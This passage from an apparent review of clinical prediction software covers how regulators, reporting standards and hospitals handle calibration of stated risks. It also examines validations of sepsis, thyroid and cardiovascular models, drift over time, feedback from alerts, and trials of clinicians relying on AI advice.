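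Risk calculators are harder to classify. In its 2022 guidance, the FDA treated a risk probability or risk score for a specific disease as a specific diagnostic output, so the software failed the third criterion and was a device. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, point out that the FDA deleted this passage in January 2026 without adopting the opposite view. The agency still holds that software fails the third criterion if it gives one specific output or directive. But if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria, the FDA does not intend to enforce the device requirements, a policy known as enforcement discretion. Two of the FDA's examples are risk predictions, and for each it describes changes that would bring the software back under its oversight.

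| Prediction the FDA leaves alone | Change that brings it back under oversight |
|---|---|
| Future cardiovascular events, from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test | The prediction covers the next 24 hours |
| The same | The software also uses genetic variants with no established relevance |
| Death or complications within 90 days or a year of a lung transplant, to help plan before surgery | The software predicts death during surgery or the hospital stay from near real-time measurements, to guide immediate action |
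| The same | The software also uses images, genomic data or other sources that are not well accepted for this purpose |

The FDA decides whether software is a device by urgency and type of input, not by how well the stated risks match outcomes. Software that detects sepsis from patient records and sounds an alarm is still a device, and so is software that predicts hospital admission for heart failure from daily readings. Gonzalez and Newberger note that the FDA gives no cut-off between 24 hours and the indefinite future, so the maker of a 30-day risk score has to guess whether it is a device.

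The risk examples also don't fit the policy well. A 12% cardiovascular risk is not a treatment option, let alone the only appropriate one. Whether that risk justifies a statin depends on the decision threshold.

A hospital can compare predicted 24-hour sepsis risks with outcomes within months. Checking a ten-year cardiovascular risk takes ten years of follow-up, or old records that happen to contain all the inputs. The predictions the FDA now leaves to developers therefore include some whose errors take the longest to show up.

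Software under enforcement discretion is still legally a device, and Gonzalez and Newberger note that the FDA can withdraw its discretion if it sees a need. Even fully exempt software can lose its exemption if the health secretary issues an order, after notice and comment, finding that a software function would be reasonably likely to have serious adverse health consequences.

### What a clinician can review alone

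For software it does not review, the FDA relies on the fourth criterion. It recommends that developers describe in plain language how they built and validated the algorithm, what data they used and what their validation studies found, so that clinicians can judge how the software might perform on their own patients. It also recommends that the output flag missing or unexpected inputs.

In one FDA example, a program trained on 100,000 cases from 10 sites suggests follow-up after a mammogram. Its labelling states its purpose and its users have time to think, but it still counts as a device because clinicians cannot find out which inputs it used, whether the validation data were independent of the development data, or which variables drove the recommendation.

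This puts some pressure on developers to disclose a validation study, but they choose the measures, and the guidance never mentions calibration. A developer can report only a good AUROC and a description of the patients. Gonzalez and Newberger also read the 2026 text as calling for less detailed disclosure than the 2022 text did, which they welcome for companies with complex or proprietary algorithms.

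Clinicians can independently review a recommendation more easily than a probability. When the software displays "consider a statin", a clinician can look up the guideline and check that the patient fits it. If it displays a 12% risk instead, the clinician can confirm the blood pressure and agree that smoking raises the risk, but nothing in one patient's record shows whether the figure should have been 6%. Even a careful clinician with plenty of time therefore needs someone else to test the system's calibration.

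### What the FDA asks about devices

For software that is a medical device, the most relevant text is FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), draft guidance on what makers should submit before sale. It uses "calibration" in two senses. Makers should describe any calibration that users must perform regularly to maintain performance, which is equipment upkeep. They should also provide "an explanation of any calibration of the model output", which is the statistical sense. A company that had used logistic recalibration to turn raw scores into probabilities would describe that step here, but the description would not show that the probabilities match outcomes in new patients.

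If a maker runs a calibration test, other parts of the draft would make it more credible. Test data should generally come from different sites than the development data, and the FDA suggests that at least three geographically diverse US sites may be appropriate. The FDA also asks for subgroup analyses and an account of any differences between the tested and marketed versions. It says it will decide what testing a product needs case by case, according to risk, so a reviewer can ask for a calibration curve even though no general rule requires one.

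The draft goes into some detail on settings that users can change. A maker should list every configurable element, including alert thresholds, inputs and any model parameters that users set, and should explain:

- who makes each choice, and what training that person needs
- whether the setting applies to one patient, one site or a whole hospital network
- how users can tell which settings are active
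- what performance to expect at each predefined operating point, and how the maker chose those points
- how the settings might affect users' decisions

Few official texts go this far in treating the organisation that configures the software as an operator in its own right. A bedside nurse who sees only an alert could in principle find out which threshold produced it. Under the draft, the maker should describe the possible effects of these settings, which it can do from its own test data without knowing which ones a hospital will choose.

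None of this is binding, because FDA guidance only makes recommendations unless it cites a statute or regulation. The FDA still listed this text as a draft in March 2026, and *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026* puts the final version on the B-list of the agency's device centre, for work the centre does as resources allow. According to Mondaq's *"Deregulation" On The Menu* (2026), the FDA withdrew its 2017 guidance on the clinical evaluation of software on 7 January 2026. The decision support guidance it reissued three weeks later still lists a document with that title among existing policies.

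### Changing a model after authorisation

A maker that finds its model miscalibrated may hesitate to correct it, because a significant change to an authorised device can require a new submission. Predetermined change control plans are meant to solve this. In the plan, the maker describes which changes it expects to make, how it will test each one and what effect it expects. If the FDA authorises the plan together with the device, the maker can make those changes without a new submission. The National Law Review reports that the FDA issued its final guidance on such plans for AI-enabled devices on 18 August 2025, to deal with the repeated adjustments that such software may need. The FDA's device centre has put similar guidance for all medical devices on its A-list for 2026.

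Recalibration for a new hospital is an obvious use for such a plan. The maker could specify in advance how many local patients it will use, whether it will change only the intercept or also the slope, and what O:E ratio and slope the corrected model must reach on patients not used for the recalibration. Once the FDA had authorised the plan, the maker could use it only within those limits. This is probably the nearest thing to a calibration requirement in American law today, but it exists only if the maker proposes it or a reviewer insists on it. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* describes the recommendations for these plans as nonbinding too.

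### Health record software

A separate US rule, issued in 2024 and known as HTI-1, covers some tools that the FDA does not regulate. Most hospitals use electronic health record software certified under a US health department programme. Since January 2025, certified software that includes a predictive tool from the same developer has had to show users 31 items of information about that tool. They cover its purpose, its training data, how valid and fair its predictions were in test data, and whether anyone tested it on data from elsewhere.

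This transparency rule requires the developer to disclose measures of validity but lets it choose which ones, so an AUROC is enough. If no external test exists, the developer can report that there is none. A hospital that reads the entry at least learns whether to ask for a calibration curve. In December 2025 the department proposed deleting these requirements as part of a wider cut in certification rules, so hospitals could lose this information if the proposal is adopted.

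### Accuracy in European law

The European Union has no close equivalent of the four American criteria. Under its Medical Device Regulation of 2017, software that provides information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment is normally at least a class IIa device, so an independent body has to assess it before sale. A cardiovascular risk calculator that the FDA leaves to its developer would usually need this assessment in Europe. The regulation requires diagnostic devices to be accurate, precise and stable enough for their purpose, and manufacturers to state the limits of accuracy. It does not explicitly require anyone to compare stated probabilities with observed frequencies.

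The AI Act of 2024 adds duties for high-risk systems, a category that includes AI in medical devices that need outside assessment. Three of its articles come close to the subject:

- Article 13 requires instructions that state the system's accuracy and, where applicable, help users to interpret its output.
- Article 14 requires a design that lets the people overseeing the system understand its limits, guard against relying on it too much and override it.
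- Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy throughout the system's life, and the provider has to declare the accuracy metrics in the instructions.

None of the three articles mentions calibration, and they leave the choice of metrics to the provider until standards or regulators narrow it. One could still reasonably argue that Article 13 implies a calibration test for any system that shows probabilities, because nobody can correctly interpret a displayed 20% without knowing how often the event follows it.

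That choice matters because a provider could truthfully declare a model's sensitivity, specificity and AUROC in its instructions while the screen showed 80% for patients whose risk was 40%. The invented model from the cohort of 1,000 patients states twice the correct risk for everyone. At a threshold of 30%, it flags 125 of the 150 patients who have the event (83% sensitivity) and leaves unflagged 475 of the 850 who do not (56% specificity). If the maker halved every figure to its correct value and moved the threshold to 15%, the model would flag exactly the same patients, and its sensitivity, specificity and AUROC would not change.

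The high-risk duties do not yet apply to AI in medical devices. They were due to apply in August 2027, but the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law of July 2026, postponed them to 2 August 2028. The device regulation applies in the meantime.

### Reporting standards ask for more than the law

Researchers who write up prediction models face more explicit demands, though no regulator enforces them. Collins, Moons and colleagues (2024) published the *TRIPOD+AI statement*, a 27-item checklist for papers that develop or evaluate such a model. Under the checklist, researchers should specify the measures and plots they used to assess performance (its examples are discrimination, calibration and clinical utility), give the results with confidence intervals, including for important subgroups, and describe any recalibration. A paper can comply and still report very poor calibration, because the checklist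 covers only reporting and sets no standard for the model itself.

*PROBAST+AI* (2025), by Moons, Damen and colleagues, is for people who judge such papers, for instance when reviewing all the models for one disease. They answer 16 questions about a model's development and 18 about its evaluation, covering the patients, predictors, outcome and analysis. Under the original PROBAST (2019), an evaluation counted as flawed if it omitted calibration or relied only on a Hosmer-Lemeshow test. A poor rating can keep a model out of a clinical guideline, but it doesn't directly affect whether a company may sell the software.

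So a university team that publishes a risk model in a good journal will probably have to show a calibration curve, while a company that sells a similar model under the FDA's enforcement discretion may never have to show one to anyone.

### What hospitals do themselves

The remaining candidate is the hospital. *Current Use and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Predictive Models in US Hospitals* (Nong, Adler-Milstein and colleagues, 2025) analysed answers from 2,425 hospitals to a 2023 national survey. About 65% used predictive models, and 79% of those got models from the company that supplied their health record software. Of the hospitals that used models, 61% had evaluated them for accuracy on data from their own hospital or health system, and 44% had done so for bias. Local evaluation was more common among hospitals that had high operating margins, belonged to a larger system or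 built their own models.

These figures probably overstate how many hospitals test calibration. The survey question was about accuracy, so a hospital that had only computed an AUROC, or counted correct alerts for a month, could truthfully answer yes. The answers were also self-reported. Even if they are all correct, about two in five hospitals with predictive models had not checked the models' accuracy on local patients, and hospitals with thin margins were less likely to have checked.

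Kallur's *American Medical Association Releases AI Governance Framework* summarises an October 2026 framework for AI agents that carry out clinical functions. Under the framework, clinicians should evaluate performance, safety, benefit, uncertainty and fit with the patient population, more rigorously where failure would do more harm. Like the FDA's guidance, the framework is not binding, so hospitals do not have to follow it.

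Hospitals and makers also need a procedure for what to do after a test. Researchers at the Karolinska Institute in Sweden propose one called AEGIS, published in *npj Digital Medicine* on 13 October 2026. According to Newsbeast's *Τεχνητή νοημοσύνη στα νοσοκομεία*, AEGIS combines retraining on new data, monitoring and rules fixed in advance, and reaches one of four decisions on each updated model: approve, approve with conditions, send to clinicians for review, or reject. It can also raise a separate alarm about the version already in use. Farhad Abtahi, one of the researchers, says most medical AI is locked after approval, so every improvement requires retraining and revalidating the model.

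Keeping the alarm separate from the decision on the update is sensible, because the old version may have become unsafe while still running on the wards, even if the new one is better. Whether such a system keeps a displayed probability calibrated depends on the measures in its rules. An update that doubled everyone's stated risk could pass a rule based on the AUROC alone, but not one that also limited the O:E ratio.

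### Lighter or stricter rules

Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) recounts that critics of the FDA's 2022 guidance, including the chairman of the Senate health committee, argued that the agency had imposed conditions with no basis in the statute and had held back new decision support. FDA Commissioner Makary presented the 2026 version as a way to "cut unnecessary regulation". Industry is making a similar case about generative AI, on which the FDA published a discussion paper in August 2026. In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce supports grading devices by how independently they act and how much harm a wrong output would do. It warns that rules that are too strict or too loose could delay patients' access to useful tools and discourage investment.

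The limits of calibration testing are a better argument for lighter review before sale than any of these. A test at three hospitals provides little evidence about calibration at a fourth with different patients, as the Innsbruck study showed for coronary disease. If the figure has to be checked locally anyway, a long review beforehand provides less assurance than it seems to. Mondaq's *FDA "Cuts Red Tape" On Clinical Decision Support Software And Wearable Products* (2026) reports that Makary took a similar position, promising a new framework for AI in a "deregulatory direction" and stressing monitoring after sale.

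The January guidance relaxed the first check without creating the second. Gonzalez and Newberger think the FDA has at times been too cautious about low-risk software, but they still question whether it has put innovation ahead of patient safety. They warn that risk scores nobody has properly validated may endanger patients, and they find it unusual that the agency made these changes without asking for public comment. *Medical AI could move from treatment to prevention* (2026) reports on an article by Ahmad Guni, Hutan Ashrafian and colleagues, who find that developers and regulators have judged most approved tools on technical accuracy rather than patient outcomes, and that few tools have been evaluated prospectively once in use. They think regulation alone cannot fix this and also look to purchasing, hospital governance and clear liability.

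Monitoring after sale can replace an earlier test only where there are enough patients. If 3% of patients have the outcome, a hospital that uses the model on 5,000 patients a year would take almost three years to collect the roughly 13,700 needed for a reasonably precise O:E ratio, and clinicians would be acting on the number during that time. A maker with many customers could pool their data and finish in weeks. But a pooled ratio of 1.0 can come from one hospital at 0.7 and another of the same size at 1.3, so when the outcome is rare, a small hospital may have no quick way to check whether the number is right for its own patients.

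## Does a tool that passed once still pass elsewhere and later?

A calibration test describes one group of patients over one period. Another hospital, or the same hospital three years later, can rely on the result only if its patients, measurements and treatments are similar. External validations show that they often differ. The Epic Sepsis Model is a useful example because several teams have tested it since 2021, though most of them focused on discrimination rather than calibration.

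### The Epic Sepsis Model

Epic released version 1 of its sepsis prediction model in 2018, a logistic regression with the same weights at every hospital. In 2021 researchers at the University of Michigan tested it on 38,455 hospital stays, 7% of which involved sepsis. Its AUROC was 0.63, while Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. With the alert threshold at a score of 6, the model flagged 18% of stays but missed two thirds of the sepsis cases, and only 12% of the flagged stays involved sepsis. The researchers also plotted the model's calibration and judged it to be poor. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*, Epic said the score indicated "the probability of a likelihood of sepsis", which could lead clinicians to read a score of 6 as a 6% chance of sepsis.

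Part of the gap between the two AUROCs came from different definitions of sepsis. In University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers accepts that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but objects that it defined sepsis by billing codes alone, which he considers too imprecise to be clinically meaningful. The definition also directly affects calibration. At Mass General Brigham, a health system in Massachusetts, Dutta and colleagues applied three common definitions to the same 198,494 hospital visits and found sepsis in 2.9%, 2.0% or 1.2% of them. A model with an average stated risk of 2.9% would match the sepsis rate under the first definition but overstate it by a factor of 2.4 under the third.

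A sepsis score can also look accurate because it arrives late. University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) describes a later test on 77,000 adults. When the researchers counted predictions from every stage of the stay, patients with sepsis had higher scores than patients without it 87% of the time. But version 1 used antibiotics as an input, and a doctor who orders antibiotics already suspects an infection, so some of its high scores may only have reflected what doctors already thought. This study, too, measured discrimination, not calibration.

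Version 2 of the sepsis prediction model, released in 2022, combines many small decision trees, and each hospital can tune it on its own records. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) studied 227,091 visits at four American health systems that had already tuned the model. For each system, they found the threshold score that would catch 60% of sepsis cases.

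| Health system | Visits with sepsis | AUROC | Threshold that catches 60% | Flagged visits with sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 4.1% | 0.82 | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 6.4% | 0.85 | 29 | 26% |
| Emory | 3.5% | 0.90 | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 1.8% | 0.92 | 35 | 20% |

Version 2 ranked patients better than version 1 at every site. But even after local tuning, the same score corresponded to different frequencies of sepsis at different sites. In Oregon, 26% of visits that reached a score of 29 involved sepsis, compared with 20% of visits that reached the higher score of 35 at MetroHealth in Cleveland. The comparison is rough because patients in Oregon also stayed longer, but it is a good reason not to copy another hospital's threshold. At Michigan, a threshold of 35 would catch well under 60% of cases. Wong and colleagues drew calibration plots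 for each site but put them in a supplement, and their main results concern ranking and the number of alerts.

Dutta and colleagues calculated a calibration error. Their hospitals trained version 2 on about 250,000 local visits, then ran it for five and a half months without showing clinicians the scores. Read as percentages, the scores had an expected calibration error of 0.05 under the sepsis definition that yielded the most cases, 0.06 under the middle one and 0.07 under the one that yielded the fewest. Sepsis occurred in at most 2.9% of visits, so the average error was larger than the average risk under all three definitions.

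The three errors also suggest that the scores were too high. If they were too high throughout the range, each error plus its observed frequency should equal the average score. The sums are 7.9%, 8.0% and 8.2%, so the average score was probably about 8%, nearly three times the highest observed frequency.

Tuttle and colleagues tested version 2 without local tuning on 31,951 stays at three hospitals in the Boston area, but they did not test calibration. The AUROC was 0.86 when they used one score per stay but averaged 0.62 when they reassessed the predictions every hour. Using one score per stay makes the model look better than it is. For patients with sepsis, the analysis takes the highest score from the eight hours before onset and ignores earlier false alarms. Patients without sepsis had little time to set off an alarm, because they stayed a median of 4.7 hours, compared with 6.8 days for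 those with it. When the researchers simulated muting alerts for eight hours after each one, the AUROC fell to 0.53, close to chance. They think early false alarms silenced useful later alerts.

Few models are tested this thoroughly. A 2026 systematic review of models for sepsis in intensive care, *Artificial Intelligence Models for Mortality and Outcome Prediction*, found external validation in fewer than half of the studies and hardly any prospective evaluation. Many of the studies used the same two public databases, so a model that passes on one of them may not have been tested on patients much like those in an ordinary hospital.

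### Cardiovascular risk equations

In the British comparison of cardiovascular models, NICE Framingham ranked patients about as well as QRISK2, but at the 20% threshold it selected 206 of every 1,000 men, while QRISK2 selected 110. QRISK2 had an advantage because its developers used records from British general practices. The Framingham equations came from a study, begun in 1948, of residents of a Massachusetts town. Even the version adapted for Britain overestimated risk for British patients decades later.

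American equations have also overestimated risk in American patients. The pooled cohort equations, published by US cardiology societies in 2013, estimate the ten-year risk of a heart attack or stroke and help doctors decide who should take a statin. They were developed with data from people recruited decades earlier, and in several more recent groups, clearly fewer people had heart attacks or strokes than predicted. In 2023 the American Heart Association introduced a replacement called PREVENT, which uses newer data, adds kidney function and leaves out race. Its risk estimates are generally lower, so fewer people qualify for treatment if the threshold stays the same.

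### A thyroid cancer model that erred in both directions

In *An explainable and leakage-aware machine learning model for early risk stratification*, Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) predicted which thyroid cancers would stop responding to radioactive iodine. They trained a random forest, a model that averages the predictions of many decision trees, on 212 patients from a hospital in Nanjing. They tested it on 90 other patients from that hospital and 122 from a second hospital in the same region.

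| | Same hospital | Second hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with the event | 14 of 90 | 18 of 122 |
| AUROC | 0.896 | 0.892 |
| Average stated risk | 7.3% | 24.1% |
| Observed frequency | 15.6% | 14.8% |
| O:E ratio | 2.129 | 0.613 |
| Calibration slope | 0.366 | 0.304 |

The stated risks were less than half the observed frequency at the first hospital and about 60% too high at the second, errors that the AUROC does not show. Both O:E ratios are imprecise because there were so few events. However, their rough 95% intervals, 1.3 to 3.4 at the first hospital and 0.40 to 0.94 at the second, lie on opposite sides of 1, so chance is unlikely to explain why the errors went in opposite directions.

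The errors were largest in the group the researchers labelled high-risk, where the figure was most likely to change a patient's treatment. At the first hospital, the average stated risk in this group was 41%, but 12 of 16 patients (75%) had the event. At the second, the average stated risk was 68%, but only 16 of 43 patients (37%) had the event. A doctor at the second hospital who quoted the displayed figure to these patients would, on average, have told them their risk was nearly twice as high as it was.

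The event was about equally common at both hospitals, so prevalence does not explain the difference. But a mutation that raises the model's estimate was present in 24% of patients at the second hospital and only 2% of the test patients at the first. Tan and colleagues also suspect differences between the laboratory tests for thyroglobulin, a protein the model uses as an input.

Shorter follow-up at the second hospital is another likely cause. Median follow-up was 16 months there but 33 months or more at the first, and the researchers counted the event whenever it appeared, with no fixed time window. Some patients at the second hospital may not have had the event yet, so the true overestimate could be smaller than the O:E ratio suggests. The lack of a fixed window also makes it unclear whether a displayed 24% covers one year or five.

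Tan and colleagues recommend local recalibration and regard the loss of calibration as correctable. It often is, but 18 events are a weak basis for estimating a correction, and a new intercept and slope would not supply the missing time window.

### Causes of lost calibration

A difference in prevalence is the easiest cause to calculate. Suppose that patients with the event look the same to the model in both places, and that patients without it do too. Then

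correct odds in new setting = stated odds × (odds of the event in new setting / odds of the event in old setting)

The sepsis rate was 6.4% in Oregon and 1.8% at MetroHealth. Under these assumptions, a stated risk of 20% that was correct in Oregon would correspond to about 6% at MetroHealth. If the software still showed 20% there, clinicians would see about three times the actual risk.

A model can also underestimate risk in a new setting. *New clinical prediction model for early recognition of sepsis* describes a model for primary care that its developers then tested on 440 patients at a Dutch teaching hospital, 37% of whom had sepsis. Sepsis was 1.4 times as common as one version of the model predicted and 1.5 times as common as the other predicted, although the AUROCs were 0.80 and 0.84. One plausible reason is that doctors send patients to hospital partly because of things the model does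 not include, such as how ill they look. If so, two people with the same temperature and blood pressure would have different risks if one was in primary care and the other in hospital.

The mix of patients affects discrimination too. In the study by Dutta and colleagues, the AUROC was 0.89 overall but 0.75 among patients admitted through the emergency department. About two thirds of all visits were by emergency patients who went home, and only 0.3% of these patients had sepsis, so the model could easily rank most of them correctly. The lower figure is more relevant to a hospital that wants the score only for admitted patients.

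Overfitting, in which a model learns chance patterns from its development data, mostly makes stated risks too extreme. The thyroid model was developed from only 32 events, with 12 possible predictors. Its slope was already 0.366 at its own hospital, so most of the error in spread cannot have come from the move. The model gave 61 of the test patients there, about two thirds, a stated risk that rounds to 0.0%, yet two of them had the event.

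Measurement differences are harder to notice because the input has the same name everywhere. Van Calster and colleagues note that blood marker values vary with the test kit, and ultrasound measurements with the person taking them. If one laboratory's kit reads 10% high, a model that predicts higher risk at higher marker values will overestimate the risk of every patient tested there. The looser recording of chest pain in Innsbruck had a similar effect.

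Sometimes a model that is miscalibrated at a new site was already miscalibrated where it was developed. In *Behavioral and psychosocial indicators for depression and anxiety risk stratification*, Mao, He and colleagues (2026) predicted which students would have high scores on questionnaires for depression and anxiety, then tested their models unchanged on 1,468 students at another university. Both AUROCs there were about 0.81. The calibration intercepts were −0.67 for depression and −1.23 for anxiety, which suggests that the models overestimated risk, but they had already been −0.89 and −0.96 in the development sample. The Brier score for anxiety was 0.063, worse than the 0.051 that would result from giving every student the overall frequency of 5.4% (lower is better). Checking calibration in the development sample would have revealed much of the problem before the models were tested elsewhere.

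### Change over time

A model that stays in one hospital can lose its calibration too. Van Calster and colleagues cite changes in referral and treatment policy, such as those in fertility treatment. Over about ten years, European clinics moved towards transferring fewer embryos at a time, and better freezing let them store more for later attempts. A model built on data from older treatments may no longer predict the chance of a live birth accurately, even if it still ranks couples well.

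EuroSCORE, a model that predicts the risk of death after heart surgery, was based on European patients from 1995. As surgery became safer, the risks it predicted became too high, and its developers published a new version in 2012.

Small annual changes add up. If the event becomes 5% less common each year than the year before and the model stays the same, an O:E ratio that starts at 1 will fall to 0.77 after five years and 0.60 after ten. At ten years, a stated risk of 20% would correspond to an actual risk of about 12%. Real changes are rarely this smooth, and a new laboratory kit or a software update can shift the figures suddenly, as version changes in tuberculosis software have done.

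Many searches for drift would miss this kind of change. Dutta and colleagues calculated the AUROC of version 2 every week for nearly six months and detected no drift. They also tracked the area under the precision-recall curve, which depends on how common sepsis is and on how well the model ranks patients. Neither measure compares scores with observed frequencies, so stable values suggest that ranking did not worsen but do not show that calibration held. The study ran from March to August, so it missed most of the winter, when respiratory infections bring in a different mix of patients.

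Tracking the O:E ratio is more informative but slower. Suppose a hospital uses a model on 2,000 patients a month, of whom 60 (3%) are expected to have the event. Even with perfect calibration, the monthly ratio will often fall between about 0.78 and 1.28. The hospital would notice within a month if the event rate had halved, but it would need about seven months of data to detect a 10% change reliably. By then the calibration may have drifted further, and averaging over seven months partly hides the drift.

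### When the prediction changes the outcome

Clinical software exists to change what clinicians do. If it works, it also changes the outcomes that testers use to check it.

This time, the stated risks of 5%, 15% and 40% in the invented cohort of 1,000 patients are correct. Without special treatment, 80 of the 200 patients at 40% would have the event. If the hospital treats everyone above a threshold of 30%, and the treatment prevents half of the events, only 40 of these 200 patients have the event. Their observed frequency is 20%, so the stated 40% looks twice as high as it should be. Because the model helped the hospital prevent 40 events, it looks worse on two measures. The O:E ratio for the whole cohort falls from 1 to 0.73, and the AUROC falls from 0.75 to 0.67.

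A hospital cannot use outcome data alone to distinguish this model from one whose high figures were wrong from the start, because in both cases the screen shows 40% and the event follows in 20% of patients. The hospital should recalibrate the faulty model, but recalibrating the useful one would do harm. It would lower the stated risk of the 200 patients to about 20%, which is below the threshold, so the hospital would stop treating them and about 80 would have the event instead of about 40.

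Continuous updating, which Van Calster and colleagues describe as increasingly popular, could repeat this mistake automatically. After the 80 events, the next update would raise the stated risk back to 40% and treatment would resume. The figure could then swing between 20% and 40% even though the patients had not changed.

The same problem makes the record of the pooled cohort equations harder to interpret. Some participants in the later studies began taking statins during follow-up, which prevented some heart attacks and strokes. Part of the apparent overprediction may therefore be due to treatment, and the rest to predicted risks that really were too high for newer patients.

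A self-fulfilling prediction makes a wrong figure look right. Suppose a model gives 150 patients with severe brain injuries a 90% risk of death, when their risk with full treatment is 70%. Because of the figure, doctors withdraw life support from 100 of them, and all 100 die. Of the 50 who continue to receive full treatment, 35 die. In total, 135 of the 150 patients die, which is 90%. The model passes its calibration test, although about 30 of the 100 patients taken off life support would have survived with full treatment. A model retrained on these data would predict the same 90% risk.

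A sepsis alert can affect whether it is later counted as correct, because the definition of sepsis depends partly on what clinicians do. Wong and colleagues used the research definition Sepsis-3, which counts a patient as having a suspected infection if clinicians order a culture and give antibiotics. An alert may prompt a doctor to do both. If the patient's organs are failing for another reason, the patient will then meet the definition, and the alert will count as correct. Suppose 200 of 1,000 flagged patients would have met the definition anyway, and alerts lead doctors to order cultures and antibiotics for another 50 whose organ failure has a different cause. The measured share of correct alerts rises from 20% to 25%, although the model has found no additional cases of real sepsis.

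Wong and colleagues acknowledge that this may have inflated the accuracy they measured, but they give two reasons to think the effect was small. The recorded sepsis rate did not change noticeably after version 2 arrived, and the hospitals had already been using alerts from version 1. These are good reasons to think that switching versions changed little. But because alerts were already influencing doctors under version 1, the earlier rate cannot show how often the hospitals would have recorded sepsis without any alerts. The rate could also have stayed stable if alerts prevented some cases and added a similar number to the record.

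### Testing despite feedback

The cleanest solution is to run the model silently, as Dutta and Tuttle and their colleagues did. Clinicians don't see the scores, so the scores cannot influence treatment or the recorded outcome. The test therefore shows the risk under usual care, which a hospital needs to know when deciding whether to switch on the alerts. But the result describes only the period before the alerts begin, and it becomes less relevant as treatment and patients change. Wong and colleagues would have preferred to test both versions silently side by side, but their hospitals depended on the alerts for patient care.

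A hospital that already uses alerts can withhold them from a random sample of patients. Because the sample is random, its outcomes show what would have happened without the alerts. This method is slow for rare outcomes. A health system that withholds alerts from 5% of its 100,000 annual visits gets 5,000 test visits a year. At an event rate of 3%, it would again need almost three years to get a reasonably precise O:E ratio.

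Withholding alerts may also harm patients. About 150 of those 5,000 would have the event without alerts, and if alerts prevent one event in ten, withholding them causes 15 additional events a year. A larger sample would give an answer sooner but expose more patients to this risk. Alerts may also still influence the care of patients in the sample, because nurses who have learned from alerts to watch for certain signs will watch for them in all patients.

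Statistical adjustment estimates what would have happened without treatment by comparing treated and untreated patients with similar characteristics, so it does not require withholding anything. But doctors have reasons for treating one patient and not another, and many of those reasons never enter the record. Suppose that among the 200 patients with a stated risk of 40%, doctors treat the 150 who look most ill, and the other 50 have a true risk of only 20%. An analyst who uses these 50 to estimate the untreated risk of the whole group will conclude that the stated 40% is twice the true risk, although 40% is correct. Better records reduce this error, but analysts cannot verify from the same data that they have included every important reason.

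Developers can also specify which treatment the probability assumes. "Risk of death if current treatment continues" and "risk of death without treatment" are different predictions and need different tests. Stating the assumption would have exposed the problem in the brain injury example, where the figure was presented as a forecast but partly reflected the decision to withdraw care. Specifying a treatment also makes testing harder, because the patients who received it are no longer a random sample of all patients given a figure.

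Wong and colleagues say there is no standard solution for changes in clinician behaviour after a model goes live. A hospital can at least record when each alert appeared, whether anyone saw it and what treatment followed. If the ratio of observed to expected events (O:E) is low and treatment has increased among flagged patients, the alerts may be preventing events. If treatment has not changed, the hospital has more reason to suspect the model's predictions.

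## Do people decide better when the confidence is calibrated?

A calibrated probability helps a patient only if it leads the person reading it to a better decision. In the cleanest test, two groups of clinicians would see the same cases and the same advice, one group with calibrated probabilities and the other with distorted ones, and researchers would compare both groups' decisions with the correct answers. Researchers have come close to this design with lay participants, but with clinicians they have mostly tested other changes, such as wrong advice, colour-coded warnings or reminders of who is responsible.

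A good confidence display should reduce both over-reliance (following wrong advice, also called automation bias) and under-reliance (rejecting correct advice). An experiment that only counts how often people follow the advice cannot show whether a display does this, because the count also rises when they follow wrong advice.

### Radiologists who saw probabilities

In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues had 180 radiologists assess chest X-rays with and without an AI program's probabilities for each finding, and with and without the patient's clinical history, which the program did not use. The program alone was more accurate than almost two thirds of the radiologists. Yet seeing its probabilities did not improve their assessments on average, while seeing the history did. The probabilities improved assessments when the program was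 confident and made them worse when it was uncertain.

The researchers compared the radiologists' updated probabilities with Bayes' rule, which gives the correct way to combine evidence:

odds after new evidence = odds before × (frequency of the evidence in patients with the condition / frequency in patients without it)

The radiologists departed from the rule in two ways. They gave the program's probability too little weight compared with their own reading, and they treated the two as independent evidence, although both were based on the same image.

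The second error can be large. Suppose 10% of patients have pneumonia, a radiologist puts one patient's risk at 30%, and the program also shows 30%. The correct combined probability is 62% if the two estimates rest on independent evidence, but still 30% if both rest entirely on the same shadow in the image. Both estimates can be perfectly calibrated in either case, so the radiologist cannot use a calibration test to determine which answer is right.

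One of these errors gives the program too little influence and the other gives it too much, but they did not cancel out. Agarwal and colleagues concluded that, unless radiologists can learn to avoid these errors, it would usually be better to give a case either to the program alone or to a radiologist alone than to a radiologist who sees the program's output.

### When the advice is wrong

Biased predictions can make clinicians less accurate. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (*JAMA*, 2023), Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues asked 457 American hospital clinicians to judge whether patients in written cases had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. The clinicians were right 73% of the time without help. Predictions from a standard model raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points, but predictions from a deliberately biased model lowered it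 by 11.3 points. One biased model, for example, gave patients with a body mass index of 30 or more a high likelihood of heart failure. Showing clinicians which parts of the X-ray had influenced the model did not significantly reduce the loss of accuracy.

The biased predictions favoured different diagnoses from the standard ones as well as giving different numbers, so the trial does not isolate the effect of calibration. It does show that clinicians cannot be relied on to notice a wrong figure and discount it. A separate calibration curve for patients with a high body mass index would probably have revealed the heart failure model's bias before any clinician used it.

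Training does not solve the problem either. NEJM Clinician summarises a trial in which 44 physicians who had taken a 20-hour course in AI assessed six fictitious patients and could consult ChatGPT (GPT-4o). One group's suggestions were error-free, and the other's contained deliberate, clinically significant errors. About 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, and the group with flawed suggestions did significantly worse.

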